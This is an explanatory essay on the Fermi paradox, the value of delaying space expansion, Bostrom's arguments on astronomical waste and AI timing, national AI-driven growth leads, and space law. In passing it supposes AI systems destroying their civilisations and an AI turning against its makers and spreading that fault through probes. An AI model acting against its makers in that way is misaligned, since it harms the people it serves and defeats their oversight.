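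Suppose, for illustration, that the expected number of other civilisations in the galaxy could be anything from one in a million to 10,000, with every power of ten equally likely. The probability that there are no others is then about 57 per cent, even though the average over that range is about 430. The average is high because it includes a small chance of a very crowded galaxy.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord calculated how likely we are to be alone, using the ranges of values that scientists defend for each factor in the Drake equation, including the chance that life begins at all. They found a probability of between 53 and 99.6 per cent that we are alone in the galaxy, and between 39 and 85 per cent that we are alone in the observable universe. Anyone who accepts estimates like these should not be surprised that we have seen no sign of other civilisations.

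If other civilisations are rare, that barely weakens the expansion claim. If none has ever existed, none has tried to expand, and we can't learn from the empty sky whether an attempt would succeed. Hanson's "great filter" is whatever makes it so unlikely that a given piece of dead matter will lead to life that spreads and lasts. The filter might have been the origin of life, which is behind us, or something that stops civilisations at about our stage.

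Discoveries in biology could help show whether the filter is behind us or ahead of us. If astronomers found that life had begun independently on another planet, the origin of life would be less likely to be the filter, and an obstacle ahead of us would be more likely. Kipping suspects that life begins easily, because it appeared early on Earth. But intelligence took billions of years to follow, so a planet where life began late might not have had time to produce anyone who could study the question. We might therefore see an early start on our own planet even if life rarely begins.

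Some writers place the filter at AI. Ivliev cites a proposal by the astronomer Michael Garrett that rapid AI development destroys or destabilises civilisations before they are secure on more than one planet. This would explain the empty sky only if the AI systems disappear as well, since a system that outlived its makers could expand in their place. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, accounts for the machines' disappearance by supposing that falling birth rates end civilisations and that their machines, being unconscious tools, then stop working. But a tool doesn't need consciousness to carry out its last instructions, so a replicating probe that had already left would keep copying itself even if its makers died out.

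### Expanders that are too far away or too recent

Expansion might also have begun somewhere without having reached us. The faster the expanders travel, the less warning anyone gets, because their probes follow closely behind the light that would reveal them. For an expander that starts at distance D and travels at speed v, the warning time is

$$\frac{D}{v} - \frac{D}{c}$$

where c is the speed of light. The last column below assumes that expanders start at random places and times, and it covers those whose first light has reached us. Both columns ignore the expansion of space.

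| Speed of expansion | Warning from a billion light-years away | Share of expanders whose probes have not yet reached us |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent of light speed | 1 billion years | 88 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 250 million years | 49 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 10 million years | 3 per cent |

The real warning time would be shorter. Olson assumes that the first thin wave of probes is invisible and that a galaxy changes its appearance only after a "saturation time", once large-scale engineering is under way. If the saturation time were more than 10 million years, the fastest probes in the table would arrive before anyone here saw a change. An empty sky is good evidence against slow expanders nearby but weak evidence against very fast ones.

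Olson's model requires only a few civilisations to expand, and he notes that these must be rare for the model to fit what we see. Civilisations that stay at home take up so little of the universe that they hardly slow the others down.

Hanson and three colleagues gave another reason to think that such expanders exist. If intelligent life has to pass through several very unlikely steps, the chance that it has appeared rises steeply with time. With six steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance by 64. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by supposing that expanders fill the universe, so that a civilisation can evolve independently only before they arrive.

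From this they estimate that expanders already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that we could meet some in 200 million to two billion years. We see no expanders because they travel so fast, a point the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made in the title of his blog post on the model, *Once we can see them, it's too late*. The estimate assumes that our early date needs a special explanation, but we may not be unusually early if planets around small stars are rarely habitable. The model also assumes that expansion is possible, so it shows how an empty sky could be consistent with fast expansion but is not evidence for such expansion.

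### Minds that stay at home

Other writers deny the fourth premise. The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković has argued that advanced civilisations are more likely to improve how they use their resources than to seek more territory. He compares them to compact city-states rather than empires. Computing gives this idea some physical support. Erasing one bit of data at temperature T takes at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

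where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. A computer at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, could therefore erase a hundred times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature.

Distance is another reason to stay compact. A computer near Proxima Centauri would take at least 8.4 years to answer a question from Earth, so it would add little to a single mind that needs its parts to exchange results quickly.

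An efficient civilisation would still benefit from more energy, though. Cooling brings a one-time hundredfold gain, while a hundred billion stars like the Sun would supply a hundred billion times the Sun's energy. Each extra joule would also support more computing in an efficient civilisation than in a wasteful one. Ćirković's argument is strongest for a civilisation with one particular task and enough resources to finish it.

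Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that extra resources eventually bring too little benefit to justify settling a whole galaxy. He cites studies in which people's well-being rises with the logarithm of their income, so that every doubling is worth the same. Going from today's energy use to the Sun's whole output would take 44 doublings, and adding a hundred billion similar stars would take about 37 more. If the same holds for energy, settling the galaxy would be worth nearly as much as all that earlier growth. Logarithmic returns alone therefore don't keep a civilisation at home, though they could if it also discounted the future heavily.

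In an article published in May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergei Popov expects AI to make the decision. As Ivliev describes the proposal, civilisations become too complex for their members to manage, so they delegate strategy to AI systems, which see no point in expansion motivated by prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks a rational system would still want backups in case of disaster, provided that

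$$pV > c$$

where p is the probability of a disaster that would end a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value of surviving it, and c is the cost of the backups. If c is tiny, even a small risk seems to justify a few probes.

The formula overstates the case for expansion because it assumes that backups remove the whole risk. If the most likely disaster is an AI system turning against its makers, a probe might carry the same fault to the next star. Backups could also become rivals. Still, Popov's argument works only if every AI system in charge of a civilisation rejects every kind of probe, and Ivliev's requires just a single exception.

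### Expansion that nobody notices

Ivliev's main proposal concerns the fifth premise. He expects successful expansion to consist of small machines that carry archives, instruments and perhaps genetic material, replicate under strict limits and use little energy. His example, a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of light speed, has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10^13 joules, which the world now uses in about two and a half seconds. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of some 10,000 stars within 100 light-years.

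Even Freitas's 500-tonne seed, at that speed, would have only as much kinetic energy as the world uses in about 35 hours. Launch losses and braking fuel would add to the energy needed. Building a probe that still works after 10,000 years is harder than supplying that energy.

Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation near us reached this stage, because its probes would probably be here if one had. Quiet expansion weakens the evidence for that conclusion, since Ivliev concedes that a small, inactive object would be very hard to detect and that searches for such objects remain underdeveloped. If past searches had a 1 per cent chance of finding a probe, finding nothing lowers the odds that one is here by only 1 per cent.

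Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, argues that fast progress itself could hide civilisations. He supposes that others can detect a technology only while its level is between K_min and K_max. If technology grows at a rate α, the detection window lasts

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

Garrett assumes a millionfold improvement between the two levels, which is about 20 doublings, so the window lasts about 20 times the doubling time. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, he expects about 0.01 detectable civilisations in the galaxy for each year of the window.

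| Doubling time of technology | Detection window | Detectable civilisations now |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 20 years | 0.2 |

This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of radio signals, since our own powerful broadcasts have given way to weaker and more directional ones within 50 years. It explains the lack of visitors much less well, because a civilisation that stops using radio can still send probes. Any large industry also has to shed heat, whatever technology it uses, and Garrett himself recommends searching for the waste heat of very large structures.

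### Searches for waste heat

A Dyson swarm absorbs starlight and re-emits the energy as heat. A swarm at around room temperature would emit most of that heat as infrared light with a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. The star would look dimmer in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. Natural dust produces much the same effect, so astronomers have to rule it out before claiming a discovery.

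The largest search of galaxies is the G-HAT survey, which used NASA's infrared space telescope WISE and reported on about 100,000 galaxies in 2015. None was turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into heat. Fifty gave off enough infrared that they could be turning more than half their starlight into heat, but dust in galaxies that are forming many stars can also explain such readings. If the sample is typical, fewer than about 3 in 100,000 galaxies have a civilisation that uses nearly all of its galaxy's starlight.

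Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2015) took the result as a reason to reconsider the assumption that advanced civilisations keep using more energy until they have harnessed a whole galaxy. The survey provides little evidence about civilisations that use less energy, because it would have missed one that collected a thousandth of the light of every star in its galaxy.

In 2024, the Swedish-led Project Hephaistos searched for Dyson swarms around about five million individual stars by comparing visible and infrared measurements. It found seven candidates whose extra infrared light had no obvious explanation. Later radio observations suggest that the extra light from three of them comes from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. Even if all seven were Dyson swarms, only about one star in 700,000 would have one. Nearly complete swarms are therefore rare in the sample, but the sample covers a tiny fraction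 of the galaxy's stars.

### Why one exception is enough

As Hart pointed out in 1975, a motive for staying at home explains Fact A only if it applies to every civilisation at every stage of its history. The inhabitants of a planet around Vega might have preferred spiritual contemplation to space travel in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently, as might the inhabitants of planets around Sirius or Altair.

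If N civilisations could expand and each does so with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that none does is

$$(1-q)^N \approx e^{-qN}$$

Garrett's optimistic figures imply one new civilisation per century, or 100 million over 10 billion years. The probability that a given civilisation ever launched a lasting wave of probes would have to be below about 7 in a billion for there to be even a 50% chance that none did. For the 10,000 civilisations that Hart considered, the limit is 7 in 100,000.

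A civilisation also rarely makes such a decision as a single body. Governments, companies, religious groups and individual AI systems might all be able to launch a probe, and one launch could be enough. If each of 10,000 civilisations contained 100 such groups, there would be a million groups that could expand, and each one's probability of doing so would have to be below 7 in 10 million. Ivliev makes the same point about AI, which may carry out many different goals without making them more alike.

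These numbers depend on the decisions being independent. A world government or a dominant AI system could control every launch from its planet and keep the same policy for millions of years, so the planet's many decisions would become one. To explain the empty sky, such control would still have to arise on nearly every planet that produced a civilisation. A single early civilisation could instead prevent all others from expanding, but it would first have to spread across the galaxy to police it.

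Expansion could also begin often and then die out. Ivliev cites a model by Geoffrey Landis in which some colonies send out ships and others don't. If too few colonies send ships, settlement stops and leaves large regions empty. This explains the silence without assuming that every civilization refuses to expand, but the model fits human settlers, whose interests may change, better than probes that all run the same program.

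An obstacle in physics or engineering could prevent expansion whatever civilisations chose to do. If dust destroyed every fast probe, or no machine could keep copying itself reliably for thousands of years, every attempt would fail for the same reason. Such an obstacle would explain the empty sky as well as the rarity of civilisations does, but it would also stop our own machines.

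## What faster progress changes in the long run

If physics and engineering allow expansion into space, people or their machines could eventually spread there with or without a technology explosion. Faster progress would bring the date forward, perhaps by centuries, but would hardly change how much of the universe they finally reach. It could greatly affect who gets there first and how well people make decisions along the way.

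### The cost of delay

Because space is expanding, some galaxies pass out of reach every year. Ord puts the loss at about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion of everything a civilisation could still reach.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00000002 per cent |
| 1,000 years | 0.00002 per cent |
| 1 million years | 0.02 per cent |
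| 100 million years | 2 per cent |
| 1 billion years | 20 per cent |
| 10 billion years | 80 per cent |

A thousand years of delay would put about 3,000 of 20 billion galaxies out of reach (the second row multiplies Ord's yearly figure by 1,000). A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take five million years to reach Andromeda, so leaving a thousand years late would delay its arrival by only 0.02 per cent of the journey time.

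Slightly better engines would make up for leaving a thousand years later. If the earlier probe travelled at half the speed of light, the later one would need to go about nine metres a second faster, roughly the speed of a good sprinter, to reach as many galaxies.

Rival civilisations would make little difference to this. If two of them expanded towards each other at nearly the speed of light and one left a thousand years late, the border between them would move by about 500 light-years. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) therefore rejects "a grand strategy of haste".

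### Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste

The loss from delay looks very different when measured in lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy and about 10 trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, we would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers simulated people instead, the figure would be about 10^29 lives a second. A utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

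Bostrom argues that this is the wrong conclusion, because the same reasoning makes it even more important that expansion happens at all. In simplified form, the expected value of expansion is proportional to

$$p\,(T-d)$$

where p is the chance that it ever happens, T is how long the resources last and d is the delay. If T is a billion years, raising p from 98 to 99 per cent makes up for a delay of about ten million years. Ord's figures would allow an even longer one, since it takes about 50 million years to lose 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies.

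Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should concentrate on reducing existential risk, the risk that something destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limits what it can achieve. By Ord's figures, expanding a thousand years sooner would be worthwhile only if it raised that risk by less than about one in five million. People now often use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for failed rather than delayed expansion, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry of that name.

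Waiting can be dangerous too. If war, disease and other hazards had a one in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation each year, the chance of disaster over a thousand years would be about 9.5 per cent, nearly half a million times the proportion of galaxies lost. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument could still favour speed if better technology would remove those hazards, but almost entirely for safety rather than to reach galaxies before they recede.

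The argument also assumes that the future lives would be worth living and that their value adds up without limit. Bostrom says the cost of delay would be enormous even if future benefits were discounted somewhat. Discounting does more to weaken his case for ranking safety far above speed. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a one-year delay lowers the value of expansion by about 1 per cent, as much as a fall in the chance of success from 100 to 99 per cent.

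### If only living people count

Many people don't think it harms anyone if a possible person never exists. On the simple "person-affecting" view that Bostrom considers, our obligations are mainly to people who already exist or will exist anyway. He estimated in 2003 that, on this view, each living person would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction, a terrible loss but one he thought comparable in scale to those from poverty and disease. Someone with this view also has a reason to hurry, because living people can benefit from a new technology only if they survive until it arrives.

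Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how much risk this would justify. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that AI far more capable than people could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the AI had a probability x of killing everyone at once, building it would increase life expectancy as long as

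$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

In a fuller model, developers can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is then usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Bostrom suggests developing the AI quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it into full use.

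The two views differ greatly on when delay is worthwhile because they measure the losses from waiting differently. About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to about one in 130 of the world's population each year. If AI could have saved nearly all of them, a year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowers the risk of AI killing everyone by about one in 130. If all possible future lives count, a reduction of one in five billion is enough.

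But the benefit in Bostrom's 2026 model comes from medicine and doesn't require anyone to leave Earth. Living people would also have little use for other galaxies. If eight billion people shared the Sun's output equally, each would have more than 2,000 times as much energy as the whole world uses now.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* answers critics by presenting the person-affecting view as one component of a more plausible ethics, not as the right view overall. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means the 97 per cent threshold can't settle policy by itself.

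Bostrom was partly replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to ban the development of advanced AI. If a ban lasted 50 years, the reachable universe would shrink by one part in 100 million, but most of today's adults would die before the ban ended. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligent AI, because the danger will become easier to see as systems improve.

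### When a small lead grows

A delay that hardly matters to humanity as a whole could matter a lot to one country if its rivals don't wait. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the country that leads in AI could dominate the others economically without attacking anyone.

Suppose two countries of equal size automate their industries a year apart, and each doubles its output every year once it begins. The leader is twice as large when the follower begins, and it stays twice as large as both keep growing.

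The result changes if growth accelerates. Forethought uses the equation

$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the pace. The table sets k at 0.5, so that the follower also doubles its output in its first year.

| Months after the follower starts | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio if growth accelerates | Ratio if both double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
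| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 2 |
| 11 | 24 | 1.8 | 13 | 2 |
| 11.9 | 240 | 2 | 121 | 2 |

The equation gives the leader infinite output after 12 months, so some limit must stop growth before then. Suppose growth stops when output reaches 240. The follower reaches the same limit exactly one year after the leader, so the lead is enormous but brief, unless the leader uses that year to stop the follower or to take something the follower can't get later. Slower acceleration would widen the gap more gradually.

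Even a brief lead could be dangerous. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that twice a rival's output could mean 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The figure is probably based on the recent growth rate, at which output doubles in about 30 years. But a country can also have a larger economy because it has more people, which gives it no technological lead.

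Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all countries began accelerating together, the others could trade with each other and grow faster than the United States. A country or group of allies would need more than half of world output to pull away. Forethought thinks AI could raise the US share to about 70 per cent, by analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution.

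Copying is a more serious obstacle, and Forethought finds it the most convincing objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by advising factories in, say, Germany. Local engineers could then take the new robots apart and copy them. To keep its lead, the US government would have to block profitable sales for years.

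A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would stop once AI systems did all the sensitive research, since no human employee would know the secrets. That might protect the design of an AI system, but not that of a robot already sold. A long economic lead therefore seems possible but would require unusual discipline.

### Keeping a first claim

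Resources in space could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. If a country produced 90 per cent of world output and claimed 90 per cent of the solar system, others could later match its technology but not its share of energy and material.

This could happen even without accelerating growth. Suppose two space industries double every year, start L years apart, and each keep whatever they build on. When the solar system's resources run out, the leader's share is

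$$\frac{2^L}{1+2^L}$$

A one-year lead gives the leader two thirds of everything, a three-year lead gives 89 per cent, and a ten-year lead gives 99.9 per cent. Countries could avoid this by agreeing on shares in advance. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could seize more than 90 per cent of the solar system, since its rivals would have strong reasons to resist.

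One reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks that whoever starts a Dyson swarm first would have a high chance of gaining a decisive advantage, while another questions whether settling the solar system adds anything to the advantages of fast growth. The first claim to the Sun's light would be hard to defend in the early years. A swarm that doubled every year would catch only a thousandth of that light ten years before it was complete, so rivals would have plenty of room to build unless the leader kept them out by law or force.

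A faster interstellar probe could overtake one that left earlier, but the first to arrive could gain a large advantage. If it carried a small factory like NASA's lunar seed and its industry doubled every year, that industry would have as much power as a star like the Sun produces within about 70 years. A rival that arrived later with a similar factory would have far less energy and material than the first.

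Whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage probably depends on what the attacker wants. Defence looks easier if the attacker wants to capture a settled star. The attacker would have to slow down, which requires a lot of fuel and produces exhaust that the defenders could see. Reinforcements would take years to arrive, while the defenders could build weapons from local material.

Destroying a settlement in another star system is easier than conquering it, because a missile doesn't need to slow down when it arrives. One kilogram moving at 80 per cent of light speed has the energy of a 14-megaton bomb. If someone launched it from Proxima Centauri, people on Earth would have about a year's warning at most. A planet can't dodge, but a swarm of widely separated collectors could survive many such hits. The first settlers might therefore keep control of their star without being able to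 protect every city around it. This assumes weapons and sensors that follow from today's physics, and a technology explosion could produce others.

A claim could also fail without an attack. Ord warns that a civilisation's values could drift so far over long periods that its settlements stopped pursuing its original aims. A government that paid for the first probe to a star might gain nothing, even if the probe's descendants kept that star.

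### Decisions that can't wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology would speed up much more than the people who have to govern it. They compare this to a century in which technology advances normally but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They also imagine history sped up tenfold, so that President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum during the Cuban Missile Crisis. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a riskier decision.

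MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to solve some of the problems, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do. Some opportunities may also disappear before good advice is available. For example, countries might accept equal treatment in space while none knows who will lead, but once one country is ahead, it would have less reason to accept it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want work to begin now on a legal framework for property claims beyond Earth.

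The main law governing space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined. It lets all countries explore and use space but forbids them to claim territory there, including by using or occupying it. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

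The treaty doesn't specify who owns the material a company mines. The United States, Luxembourg and a few other countries let companies keep what they extract, because they consider owning ore different from owning the ground. This distinction makes sense for a small mine, but it would mean little if a company took an entire asteroid apart. The treaty also sets no limit on how much sunlight one country may collect. Any member can withdraw on a year's notice, and a fast-growing industry could double in size in that time.

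Negotiating a new treaty could take years, and a space industry might grow many times larger in that time. UN delegates spent most of the 1970s on the Moon Agreement, which calls for an international system to govern mining, but the leading space powers never joined it. An industry that doubled every year would grow 128-fold in seven years, which is about as long as those negotiations took.

### Proposals, and the case for waiting

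Several writers think the present system is already failing. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue that the space institutions of the Cold War are no longer effective. Steer (2026), in *Today's space race could turn fatal*, calls for new rules and describes the Artemis II flight around the Moon in April as mainly geopolitical. *Influencing United Nations space governance* criticizes UN resolutions for being vague about permanent settlements and the use of resources.

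Governments negotiate such rules in COPUOS, the UN's space committee. It works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Space4Peace's *Is COPUOS at a turning point?* reports that this process came under strain in 2026, when delegates disputed long-standing language. It adds that no other forum brings together governments and observers from across the space community. New rules therefore depend on a committee whose members already struggle to agree on much smaller matters.

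One proposal would bypass the UN. The Space Settlement Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City* urges the US Congress to recognise land claims by private settlements on the Moon and Mars before disputes arise. The institute, which campaigns for space settlement, argues that settlers need secure property rights. But other countries could reasonably see such a law as a way round the ban on territorial claims. It would also reward whoever arrived first, a serious drawback if a lead of a few years could decide who owns most of the solar system.

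Others think any such planning is premature. A reader of *The most important thing we'll ever do* objects that space expansion won't happen any time soon and that moral values will adapt as society develops, but offers no evidence. A better argument is that nobody has yet mined an asteroid, so people who write detailed rules for the industry now will probably get many of them wrong. The Moon Agreement is a warning, since it took effect more than 40 years ago and there is still no lunar mining for it to govern.

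This is a good reason not to write a mining code now, but a weaker reason to oppose temporary limits on how much any country or company may claim. Such limits would do almost no harm if the asteroids stayed unused, and governments could let them expire. If space industry began doubling every year, the limits would give negotiators time they could not otherwise get.
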